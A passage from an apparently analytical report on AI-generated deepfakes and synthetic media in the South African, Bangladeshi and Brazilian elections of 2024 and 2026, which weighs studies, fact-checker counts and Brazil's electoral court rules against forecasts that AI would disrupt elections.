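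The Biden video carried a visible Parrot AI watermark. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check pointed out the video's grainy picture and robotic mouth movements in an article republished by Hive Mind as *US president Joe Biden did not warn of South African sanctions*. Africa Check then made its own Biden video with the same free tool, which did not require an account. Gondwe, however, describes the clip as having "high visual fidelity" and an "uncanny" imitation of Biden's delivery. The watermark alone makes that description hard to accept. It also supports his separate argument that these videos appealed to people because they confirmed what people already felt, not because they looked real.

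| Video | Source material | Public platforms | Evidence from WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden threatens sanctions | Clip from Parrot AI | TikTok, Facebook, X | Anti-ANC groups in Gondwe's study; copies sent to Africa Check's tipline |
| Trump endorses MK | 2017 interview, new voice | TikTok, X | At least six groups in Gondwe's study |
| Eminem backs the EFF | 2009 interview, cloned voice | TikTok, Instagram, X, YouTube | EFF groups in Gondwe's study |

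Gondwe writes that the clips appeared at "critical junctures", often around rallies, debates or announcements, but gives no dates. *Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa's 2024 Polls*, a brief from the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, reports that the Biden video was on Facebook and X on 8 March. Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, posted the Trump video on X the next day. That was more than eleven weeks before the vote, which left far more time for denials than Pakistan's boycott fakes did.

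### Inside 47 groups

Between 26 February and 30 June 2024, Gondwe's 15 research assistants collected 22,384 messages from 6,283 people in 47 politically active groups. They found the groups through public invitation links and their own contacts, and asked administrators for permission to observe the closed ones. The groups ranged in size from 24 members to more than 1,000.

The assistants ran each message through MyFactChecker, an AI tool that compares claims with databases of verified information and classifies a message's emotional tone. They also judged by hand whether messages were factual, misleading or false. No peer-reviewed study had validated the tool for African languages, so bilingual coders checked its classifications and corrected any errors.

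Two assistants independently coded a random 10% of the messages. Their agreement averaged 0.92 out of 1, far higher than among the local people who labelled messages in Uttar Pradesh. The assistants would be expected to agree more often because they shared a codebook and met every week to settle their differences. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but other South Africans might have judged the messages differently.

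Gondwe does not describe any test for whether AI had made a video or recording. Fact-checkers examined the three celebrity videos separately, so this omission matters mainly for the audio clips in which Malema supposedly called for black South Africans to "reclaim land" from white people. Gondwe calls these deepfakes but adds that most such clips were "developed from true events". Malema does campaign for the state to take land without compensation, so some of the clips could have been genuine recordings that someone edited or misdescribed.

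### From one group to five others

Gondwe traced part of the Trump video's spread, from a group with more than 500 members to five other groups. Three people who belonged to more than one of these groups shared it, so at least one of them must have sent it to two or more. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding to groups might have forced that person to send it to each group separately, but would not have stopped them from sharing it.

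WhatsApp has no algorithm that recommends videos from one private group to another, so people who belong to several groups forward videos between them. This also makes a clip look more widely accepted than it is. Someone who sees the same video in three groups may take the repetition as confirmation, even if one person posted it in all three. Gondwe suggests that repetition had this effect but concedes that his data cannot show what members believed.

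Gondwe describes the spread as "horizontal, not top-down". That fits the six groups in his diagram, though he warns that the diagram is not representative of how messages generally travelled. On X, however, the top of the party helped spread the Trump video. Zuma-Sambudla, who later entered parliament for MK, shared it in a post that received more than 150,000 views, according to *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*, a case study by the American research group DFRLab. Gondwe does not explain how he ruled out that some group members had found the video on X or TikTok rather than in the first group.

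### Celebration, jokes and rejected corrections

Gondwe writes that members of MK-aligned groups celebrated Trump's endorsement as a diplomatic breakthrough and rarely questioned it. EFF supporters admired the Eminem video and shared it.

People on X treated the Trump video more playfully. Zuma-Sambudla added several laughing emojis, from which DFRLab concluded that she apparently knew it was fake. Two other accounts replied with their own deepfakes of Trump. In one, he told South Africans to ignore the "stupid party" behind the first video and vote for the rival IFP, and in the other he recommended the EFF.

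Some of the WhatsApp users may also have been joking. A party supporter can enjoy a fake endorsement, or share it to annoy opponents, without believing it. Gondwe had the replies but does not report how many seemed sincere, and he quotes none of the replies to the Trump video.

Ordinary members made the corrections in these groups, since the research team posted nothing. Some members shared links to Africa Check. Others dismissed the links as propaganda, "mainstream manipulation" or foreign interference, and replied with sarcasm, emojis and memes mocking the fact-checkers. Still, people in these groups tried to correct falsehoods, which almost never happened in the Jharkhand village's groups.

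Gondwe concludes that fact-checking "failed to slow or reverse" the spread of falsehoods in politically uniform groups. But he acknowledges in his endnotes that when a video reappeared in a group where someone had posted a fact-check, he could not always tell which came first. To measure whether corrections slowed a video, he would also have needed to estimate how far it would have spread without them, perhaps by comparing similar groups that did and did not receive a fact-check.

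Mockery is also much easier to observe than a change of mind, because a member who reads a correction and decides not to forward the video leaves no trace in the chat. Gondwe draws on the "spiral of silence", the idea that people hide opinions they think their group rejects. If he is right that members kept their doubts to themselves, the loudest replies are a poor guide to how the rest of the group took a correction.

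Distrust of fact-checkers also appeared on TikTok. When Africa Check posted a video there about a voting rumour, one user asked, "How do we even know if the Africa check is genuine?" Gondwe acknowledges that he had no data from public platforms to compare with the WhatsApp groups.

### The missing numbers

Gondwe writes that WhatsApp groups became "saturated" with convincing AI content, but he does not say what share of the 22,384 messages contained any. He also does not report how many copies of the three videos his assistants found, or how many groups received them, apart from the six in the Trump diagram. There is also no earlier measurement to support his description of the election as a "watershed".

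The study's most precise percentages cover all the messages it flagged as disinformation, including ordinary text rumours such as a false warning that the currency was about to crash. Of these messages, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity (such as race or religion) and 27% imitated journalism. The figures therefore do not show that 41% of AI fakes used fear. The categories also overlap, since a fake news bulletin can frighten people, but the percentages add up to 100%, so the coders must have put each message in only one category.

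Gondwe also reports that emotional messages spread much more than neutral ones, and that the three types of appeal "correlated strongly" with virality. He gives no sharing rates or correlation coefficients with which to judge either claim.

The audience figures are the most misleading. In the main text, Gondwe gives the Trump video "over 158,000 recorded views" and the Eminem video more than 173,000 viewers. Neither figure can be a WhatsApp view count, because private groups don't have one. He explains in an endnote that he estimated the first figure by adding the membership of the groups where the video appeared to public view counts from platforms such as TikTok or YouTube. He calls this an upper bound because the same people could appear in both counts. The note does not mention X, but Zuma-Sambudla's post there had more than 150,000 views. If he included those views, they would make up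 almost all of the 158,000.

The 173,000 figure is supposedly the combined membership of "several large WhatsApp groups" that supported the EFF. The largest groups in the study had a little over 1,000 members, about as many as WhatsApp allows in an ordinary group, so all 47 together could not have had 50,000 members. Gondwe based the estimate partly on how often members reposted the video, and he may have counted the same groups repeatedly. Also, not every member will have watched the video.

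### Why other investigators found so little

Researchers who looked mainly at public platforms reported different findings. In Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), the fact-checkers said they had been "ready to drown" in fake speeches by President Cyril Ramaphosa but found far less AI content than they had expected. Impersonations of politicians and celebrities were the most common kind. Most were crude, but people viewed them hundreds of thousands of times.

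Most of the falsehoods Africa Check saw did not involve AI. People invented electoral rules, forged "leaked" memos and passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally. One of the most persistent rumours, that officials give unused votes to the ANC, had circulated since at least 2011. Africa Check and its partners published 69 reports on false information during the election period, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. DFRLab also found few AI fakes compared with traditional disinformation.

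*Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen, 2024) identified only a few cases of AI disinformation and concluded that it did not appear to have had a significant impact. But the paper, written for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, treated X as the central platform for South African politics and warned that WhatsApp could carry AI material beyond the reach of fact-checkers and social media analysts. It therefore provides little evidence about private groups.

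These three accounts are also not fully independent. Van Damme and her co-authors quote Africa Check to support their conclusion, and DFRLab takes several of its examples from Africa Check. Africa Check's tipline gave it only a partial view of WhatsApp.

Gondwe and these investigators could still all be right about what they observed. Suppose members had posted each of the three celebrity videos, of Biden, Trump and Eminem, once in each of Gondwe's 47 groups. Those 141 messages would be about 0.6% of the messages he collected, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about six of them. AI content would then be rare by the measure used for images in India, where the estimate was 1.1%, but still familiar to everyone who followed the groups.

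Gondwe chose groups because they were political, so he was more likely to see partisan videos arrive and watch people respond. A broad sample of users would better show how common such videos are, but it might contain too few copies of any one video to trace how it spread.

The disagreement about "saturation" is harder to reconcile. Without a count from Gondwe's groups, there is no good reason to prefer that description to the evidence that AI fakes were a small part of the election's disinformation. DFRLab found no evidence that AI affected the result, and Gondwe does not claim that it did. He uses "political influence" to mean an effect on group conversations and partisan identity.

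### The local elections of November 2026

South Africans voted again on 4 November 2026, for local governments. Real411, a platform where voters can report harmful content, had registered 34 complaints, according to ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026). The published percentages imply that 20 concerned X, eight TikTok, and three each Facebook and WhatsApp. The complaints covered hate speech, incitement and harassment as well as false information, and the figures do not separate AI-generated content from the rest. The three WhatsApp complaints are weak evidence that little harmful content circulated there, because members of a partisan group have little reason to report a fake they like.

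One AI-generated still image from this campaign showed Ramaphosa throwing money to people from a car window. Africa Check examined copies from X and Facebook in a report carried by allAfrica as *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026).

By then, forgers could make much better videos than the ones in Gondwe's groups. The Citizen's *Beware of deepfake* describes an eight-second fake in which the leader of an anti-migrant group says her parents are Zimbabwean. Its maker may have used Google's Veo 3, which can turn one photograph into a short video with matching sound.

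In the electoral commission's surveys, the share of people confident they could recognise fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, according to allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). The drop may be a reasonable response to better fakes, but only 18% said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it.

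## Bangladesh and Brazil, which voted in 2024 and again in 2026

Bangladesh and Brazil each held elections in 2024 and again in 2026. Between those elections, AI companies released cheap text-to-video tools, which turn a written description into a short, realistic clip of people speaking. Comparing each country's two elections gives only a rough idea of how such tools affect a campaign, because other things changed too. Brazil elected mayors and councillors in 2024 and a president in 2026, Bangladesh had an uprising between its two elections, and fact-checkers were looking harder for AI by 2026. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Facebook, TikTok and other public platforms rather than from WhatsApp or Telegram.

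### Two false withdrawals in Bangladesh

Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024, and Sheikh Hasina won a fourth consecutive term as prime minister. The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the election, so independents were the main challengers in many seats. Forgers impersonated two of these independents.

Minhaj Aman, writing for Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking and media research organisation, describes deepfakes of Beauty Begum and Abdullah Nahid Nigar, candidates in different constituencies. In each video, the candidate seemed to withdraw and ask her supporters to back someone else. Raso reports in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* that the Nigar video was circulating on Facebook on polling day.

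Pakistan's boycott fakes called only for supporters to stay at home. A request to back a rival can do twice as much damage for each person who believes it, because the candidate loses a vote and her opponent gains one. A few thousand votes can also decide a close race in a single constituency. Nigar won her seat, so the video did not change the result, though it may have lost her some votes.

Other fakes helped the government. Election Law Blog quotes a pre-election press report that found pro-government news outlets and influencers promoting disinformation made with cheap AI tools. In one clip, an AI-generated news anchor attacked the United States, which Hasina's government had criticised. In another, a deepfake showed an opposition leader wavering in his support for the people of Gaza, a potentially ruinous position in a mostly Muslim country.

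Even so, BOOM described deepfakes in Bangladesh's political disinformation as "sparse", and Aman concluded that AI-generated disinformation was not widespread in the election. Both based their assessments on what fact-checkers had found.

### Voters who do not exist

A student-led uprising toppled Hasina later in 2024, and she fled to India. Bangladesh's next election, on 12 February 2026, was therefore far more open. One of the leading contenders was Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party whose ballot symbol is a set of scales.

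A Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television posted 35 videos in which lifelike characters introduced themselves as voters and urged others to vote for the scales. Dismislab judged that AI had generated or edited all of them, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* (2026). Md. Touhidul Islam of Dismislab noticed that the scene changed every eight seconds in two videos of this kind. Google's Veo 3 makes clips of that length, so someone had probably joined several together. Neither video carried the AI label that Meta's policy required.

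Tamara Yesmin Toma found that some Facebook pages posing as news outlets added their own logos to AI clips by Jamaat supporters and reshared them. The party's head of publicity, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, told Dismislab that the videos were "not part of any organised campaign" and that he believed "local media cells and supporters" were responsible. That may be true, since one person with a subscription could have made them. But his mention of "media cells" leaves it unclear how separate the supporters are from the party, and he added that the party itself planned to use AI more systematically.

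These videos are synthetic media but not deepfakes, because they show invented voters rather than imitating real people. This makes them harder to correct. Nigar could tell voters that she was still in the race, but no real person can disown the words of an invented shopkeeper. The statement "I prefer the scales" also contains no factual claim to check. The videos mislead viewers about how many people support the party and what sort of people they are.

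Invented voters are a more serious problem when they speak for a vulnerable group. Lokmat Times' *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026) says that Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi non-profit, reported that people had used AI to invent members of minorities who urged others to vote for particular parties. The non-profit also reported explicit AI images of women candidates. The article's headline goes further than this evidence, which covers how people used AI, not how anyone voted.

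False claims that candidates had withdrawn also returned. ASM Ferdous Rahman reported for Dismislab that an AI video claimed Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent candidate in Narayanganj-2, had stepped aside for the BNP's Nazrul Islam Azad. Angur rejected the claim in several Facebook videos. A post from a Facebook group then claimed that Azad had withdrawn in favour of Angur. In another constituency, Jubairul Hasan Arif had to hold a press conference to deny social media posts saying he had pulled out. Rahman attributes only the Angur video to AI, so the tactic did not depend on text-to-video tools.

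Some of the most inflammatory fakes were still images. In December 2025, a gunman in Dhaka shot Osman Hadi, who led a cultural organisation with roots in the uprising. Three days later, while people were arguing about who had ordered the attack, a photograph emerged that seemed to show the alleged gunman sitting with another public figure. The fact-checking organisation FactWatch found that it was AI-generated, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026).

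Foreign accounts may also have contributed. TRT World's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026) cites analysts who said that much of the disinformation came from India, though their claim covers all disinformation, not just AI-generated material.

### Sixty-four fakes or 86,000

The published counts of AI content in Bangladesh's 2026 campaign differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

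| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fact-checking organisations | Separate pieces of election misinformation made or altered with AI, 11 December to 20 February | About 64 |
| The Daily Star | AI-generated content on Facebook before the vote | Nearly 97 |
| Dismislab | AI-generated videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, 1 to 15 January | More than 800 |
| Election Commission | AI-generated misinformation before the vote | 86,000 |

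The first figure comes from the most careful work, Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, which combined the output of nine organisations that had debunked 1,185 separate pieces of political misinformation. The organisations included Dismislab, Rumor Scanner, BOOM's Bangladeshi team and the news agency AFP, according to Prothom Alo's *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls*. About 45% of the items (roughly 533) directly concerned the election, and about 12% of those involved AI.

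AI's share of election misinformation was 12%, well above the 4.7% in BOOM's Indian fact-checks from 2024. But about seven in eight false election claims did not involve AI, so Global Voices' description of the vote as the country's "first AI-saturated election" is hard to reconcile with what fact-checkers debunked. Rumor Scanner's *521 cases of Misinformation Identified in December* linked only 110 of that month's cases to the vote.

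Dismislab's count of 800 videos measures something different because it includes campaign clips, like those of the invented voters, many of which made no claim that a fact-checker could debunk. Some of the 800 were copies of the same video on different platforms. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) reports the Daily Star's figure, which covers only Facebook.

The Election Commission found its 86,000 items with a monitoring platform from the United Nations Development Programme, and classed 36,000 of them as violent or hateful, according to Digibangla Tech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls*. Fact-checkers could not have examined that many clips by hand, so software presumably did most of the sorting. As with the Indian images, even a low error rate then matters, because wrongly flagging 1% of eight million ordinary posts would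 produce 80,000 false alarms. Popular clips may also have appeared thousands of times. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many AI fakes people made, though it might fairly measure how many posts the software flagged.

None of these counts shows what went round on WhatsApp. The platforms that the sources name are Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

The commission's campaign rules banned using AI to distort facts, manipulate images or videos, or mislead voters, but they did not ban all AI campaigning. It is a matter of judgment whether an invented voter misleads people enough to break such a rule. Brazil's electoral court had tried to avoid that difficulty with a much stricter rule.

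### Brazil bans the deepfake, even with consent

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, judges disputes about them and issues binding campaign rules. The country had no federal law on AI in campaigns (Santano, 2025, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*), so the court issued its own rules in February 2024.

According to a presentation by TRE-MT, the electoral court of the state of Mato Grosso, the main 2024 rules banned deepfakes, required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, barred them from passing off chatbots as real people, and made platforms liable if they failed to comply with the rules against disinformation. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their candidacy or, if elected, their office.

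The court defines deepfakes more broadly than usual. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the definition covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The ban applies whether the material helps or harms a candidate, and even if the person shown has agreed to it. This rule would have barred Imran Khan's party from campaigning with his cloned voice and Golkar from campaigning with Suharto's.

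Judges can apply a ban this wide without deciding whether a video misled anyone or whether the politician approved it. But the ban forbids uses that few people would object to, such as dubbing a candidate's speech into an Indigenous language with an AI copy of her voice.

The deepfake ban is also hard to reconcile with the disclosure rule. According to a summary by the federal prosecution service (MPF), campaigns must label AI content that creates, replaces or alters a candidate's image or voice. This implies that such content is sometimes legal if labelled, yet the deepfake ban seems to forbid most of it in audio and video. Coura, de Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that the rules treat similar cases differently. The distinction made more sense when a forger had to start with a real video and change the face, but generative AI can now produce the same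 result without one.

### The quiet municipal elections of 2024

Brazilians elected mayors and councillors in October 2024. ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, concluded in a guide for journalists that the predicted mass use of deepfakes had not happened. The deepfakes that did circulate could still be checked. Most disinformation took older forms, such as real material presented out of context and videos cut to change their meaning.

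The court's ban may have helped, but India had no such rule and also had few hostile deepfakes that year, so it is hard to give the court much credit.

One dispute from that campaign clarified how strict the ban was. A candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, in the north-east, had posted a TikTok video in which AI altered someone's image and voice. The case reached the TSE, which held that the offence was "objective", meaning that it did not require proof of intent, and that a fine applied.

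### Three days without new fakes

On 2 March 2026 the TSE voted unanimously to tighten the rules for that year's general election. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that candidates and parties could not post AI-modified content on social media from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The restriction covers the images and voices of candidates and other public figures. It is part of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends campaign rules from 2019.

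The three-day window addresses the problem posed by Pakistan's boycott fakes and the Nigar video, which is that a court can do little about a fake that appears on the eve of an election. During the window, officials would only need to determine whether a clip was new and synthetic, not whether it was deceptive. But the people most likely to post a last-minute forgery are anonymous, and a rule for candidates and parties gives them little reason to stop.

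Fernando Neisser, a professor of electoral law, told The Rio Times that the rules concentrate on social media platforms and barely address the companies that build AI tools. He also asked how anyone could expect Instagram to detect a fake if users, courts and the federal police struggle to identify one.

The court tried to fill this gap by working with AI companies. In July 2026 it added OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, whose tool had cloned Khan's voice, to its programme against disinformation, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026). This might make it easier to ask a company whether its tool made a particular clip, but it would not help with open models that anyone can run on their own computer.

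### WhatsApp and Telegram under the rules

The Rio Times describes WhatsApp and Telegram as the main channels for political content in Brazil, but the 2026 resolution does not clearly define when its rules apply to AI-made content in private messages. Under the 2019 rules, the regulations on campaign propaganda did not apply to messages that individuals sent consensually, in private or in closed groups. That exemption would seem to cover a voter who forwards a deepfake to her relatives, but not a campaign that sends the same video to thousands of strangers. Large political groups, whose administrators may be volunteers, party workers or both, fall between these two cases.

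Even when the rules clearly apply, the court depends on a member of the chat to report the message. An order to remove a video from Facebook does not remove copies in private chats.

The court's arrangements with WhatsApp have therefore focused on how accounts behave. In 2020 the court and WhatsApp set up a form for voters to report suspected mass messaging, and WhatsApp could ban an account for mass messaging without knowing whether its messages were true.

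Telegram can do more, because it can read posts in its groups and channels, but for years it was less willing to cooperate. In March 2022 a Supreme Court justice ordered Telegram suspended across Brazil because it had ignored court orders. He lifted the suspension two days later, after the company complied, and Telegram joined the electoral court's programme that month. The threat of losing a large market seems to have secured cooperation that earlier requests had not. A similar threat could get Telegram to act against public channels in later elections, but the company would still be unable to read secret chats.

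It is unclear how much AI content circulated on either app in 2026. The monitoring project VigIA collected 314 suspect items from social networks and messaging apps between 16 and 26 August. Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026) attributes 202 occurrences to Facebook and 62 to Instagram. If each item counts once, at most 50 came from all other platforms, including TikTok, X, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram. This distribution reflects where researchers can search more than where Brazilians see political videos.

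### Counting the 2026 campaign

VigIA is a joint project of Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, and an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas. It runs suspect images and videos through three detection tools, and researchers then assess the results. When Lupa and the university FAAP studied at least 40 viral political items made with AI between February and June, detection tools often failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

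Brazil's official campaign began on 16 August, the first round was held in early October, and the presidential runoff was on 25 October. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) reported the tracker's figures for late September, and *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (The Rio Times, 2026) gave the tracker's total on the day before the runoff.

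| Period | AI items confirmed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 26 August | 282 | 26 |
| 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 21 |
| 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | 20 |

The daily average did not rise as the runoff approached. This is probably because the researchers could examine only so many items a day, though people might also have made AI content at a steady rate. By late September, the researchers had logged 1,941 suspect items but examined only 972. If AI had been as common in the unexamined items as in the examined ones, the total number of AI items would already have been about 1,840.

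VigIA classed 554 of the 920 items, or 60%, as deepfakes in the usual sense. Common examples were journalists announcing false news and celebrities endorsing candidates, much like the Bollywood fakes in India. Many of the items were jokes. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, featured in 379 items, of which 39% were humorous or satirical and 34% attacked him. Across the whole collection, the most common purpose was to promote a candidate, at 45%.

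Official campaign accounts posted 24.5% of the AI items, or about 225. About a third of these lacked the required label, compared with about two-thirds of the remaining items. Candidates and parties posted 29 of the 554 deepfakes. The threat of losing office may have restrained campaigns but not anonymous users. It is equally possible that campaigns mostly wanted flattering pictures of their own candidates and left the mockery to supporters.

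By 24 October the unlabelled share of the whole collection had fallen from 60% to 54%, which means about 44% of the items added after late September were unlabelled. Labelling may have improved after Lupa publicised its first results. But the researchers were working through a backlog, so the items they added later may not have been posted later.

AI-generated voters also appeared in Brazil, where TikTok videos of them declaring their choice for president had 7.4 million views by 24 August, according to *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026). The court's definition mentions fictitious people, so the ban appears to cover such videos whenever they favour a candidate. Yet the videos were online in the second week of the campaign, with an audience far larger than any documented for the Pakistani or Indian fakes of 2024.

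The Liberal Party also tested how the ban treats consent. Its national convention on 25 July featured an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, Correio Braziliense reported. His son Flávio was the party's presidential candidate.

### What the courts decided

Two rulings from August 2026 show how the TSE applied the rules. In one, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, the full court upheld an order to remove a video that congressman Lindbergh Farias had posted on a social network. The Liberal Party had complained about the video, which apparently used AI and carried no conspicuous label. The court treated it as negative campaigning before the campaign officially began.

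In the other case, an account whose name translates as "Brazil Satire of Power" posted a deepfake that showed Flávio Bolsonaro with the banker Daniel Vorcaro. Justice André Mendonça ordered its removal as harmful misinformation, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The account's name suggests a joke, but a viewer who received only the video on WhatsApp would not have seen the name.

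Both orders dealt with posts on public platforms, and neither disqualified a candidate. Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro in the runoff, and Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the vote. His main complaint was a Supreme Court decision to keep polling stations open longer, not AI, according to Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*.

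### More fakes, or more people looking for them?

By 1 October 2026, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital campaigning, compared with about 3,400 at the same stage in 2022, according to Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*. Such cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4% of all electoral cases, which implies a total of a little over 80,000 in both years, so a general rise in electoral litigation does not explain the increase.

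But most of these cases concern irregular online campaigning, including paid promotion, and the share involving AI is unknown. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that decisions about deepfakes rose by 356% in 2026 and puts the total since 2020 at 403. If the comparison is with one earlier year, that year had at most about 72 decisions, and 2026 at most about 330. The court also created new offences in 2024 and 2026, and in 2022 it had no rule on labelling AI for candidates to break.

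VigIA's 1,423 items are similarly weak evidence of growth, because there is no 2024 figure collected in the same way. The 2024 municipal elections are also a bad baseline because they consisted of thousands of local contests, and a fake about a small-town mayor is much less likely to reach a national fact-checker than one about Lula.

Better monitoring cannot explain most of the increase in AI videos between Bangladesh's two elections, and the content of the videos is better evidence of this than the totals. In 2023, companies could already generate a news anchor reading a script, as the pro-government clips in Bangladesh showed. But they did not yet sell cheap tools that could turn a line of text into a convincing video of a market trader talking in the street in Bengali or Portuguese. There must have been close to no videos of this kind to find when Bangladesh voted in January 2024. Two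 years later, Dismislab found more than 800 AI videos in 15 days.

The evidence of an increase is weaker for deepfakes that deceive voters about a candidate. In Bangladesh, two prominent AI videos in 2024 falsely showed candidates withdrawing, and Rahman attributes one of the false withdrawals in 2026 to AI. AI accounted for 12% of election misinformation there in 2026. That share is probably higher than in 2024, when fact-checkers could name only a few examples, but nobody calculated the 2024 share in the same way. In Brazil, VigIA found 525 deepfakes from people outside the campaigns in six weeks, which looks like a real change from 2024, when ITS Rio saw no mass use. However, an unknown number of them were satire, and VigIA was looking specifically for this kind of material.

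The videos became more realistic as well as more numerous. In 2024, fact-checkers could often spot a fake by its lip movements. By 2026, the best clues in Bangladesh included a cut every eight seconds, which will disappear as tools produce longer clips. As the videos become more convincing, trackers will miss more of them, so the count in a future election could stay flat even if the number of fakes rises.

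The trackers in both countries worked mainly from public posts, so it is unclear how many of the new videos reached family groups and other private chats. A 30-second clip of a cheerful voter is easy to download from TikTok and forward, and WhatsApp's compression would hide some of its flaws. To find out, researchers would have to ask Brazilians and Bangladeshis to donate messages, as Garimella and Chauchard did in Uttar Pradesh, and this time count the videos.

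## The forecasts for 2024 against worldwide counts and field experiments

On 10 January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and could set off civil unrest. It linked the danger to AI tools that make deepfakes and voice clones. Its list of countries due to vote included India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, although Bangladesh had already voted on 7 January.

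The ranking was a weaker forecast than it sounded. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) based it on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders. The category covers every kind of falsehood, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked only 29th over the same two years. The forecast also used the word "may", so no result could have proved it wrong. Misinformation still ranked second in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

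*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes bolder predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and of a year in which "elections get screwed up". According to *Protecting democracy* (Kalsnes and Schia, 2026), experts and commentators expected generative AI to "upend global elections". Indonesian respondents to a 2023 Ipsos poll were less sure. Of these, 89% agreed that AI made realistic fake news easier to produce, but only 45% thought it would make misinformation worse, as reported in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025), a study for the global civil society alliance CIVICUS.

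These warnings combined three claims: that forgers would make many fakes, that the fakes would deceive voters, and that the deception would change results. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For instance, more than a quarter of Indonesians in the ISEAS survey believed the fake of Prabowo speaking Arabic, but he won by a landslide.

### Counting the fakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in Wired's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In many of these, campaigns used AI to improve their material, for example by translating a speech into a language the candidate did not speak. The other 39 included four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 deceptive political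 cases worldwide.

However, a test based on intent can miss content that misleads voters. Kapoor and Narayanan put a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question in the non-deceptive half of their cases, though it could mislead the voter as badly as a forgery. By the same test, a phone call using an Indian candidate's cloned voice might count as harmless outreach, even if the person who answered believed the candidate had called personally.

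For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video that Wired had listed as AI-generated actually used a hired actor.

This is good evidence that none of the fakes required AI, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. A few hundred dollars would have bought dozens of the face swaps that Jadoun, the Indian deepfake maker, priced at under $5. Faking Imran Khan's boycott call without AI would also have taken more than money, because someone would have had to find a mimic who could pass for him and trust that person to keep quiet.

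The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, compiled a larger count from media reports around the world. IPIE (2025) describes its database as the first open one of AI incidents in elections. Van Damme reports a total of 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. India and the United States had the most, with 30 each, and a fifth of the countries had none.

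Van Damme is wrong to call all 215 incidents disinformation, because by her own account 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including some that made campaigns more accessible. Nobody could trace the origin of 46% of all the incidents.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wired database, as analysed by Kapoor and Narayanan | Known uses of AI in 2024 elections | 78, of which 39 were not deceptive |
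| German Marshall Fund, as cited by Kapoor and Narayanan | Election deepfakes since September 2023 | 133 |
| IPIE, as cited by Van Damme | AI incidents in 50 countries in 2024 | 215, including beneficial uses |
| Meta, as cited by Van Damme | AI's share of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | Less than 1% |

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the United States and more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) concluded that AI disinformation was less common and had less impact than widely expected, though they noted heavier use of AI in Pakistan, Indonesia and India.

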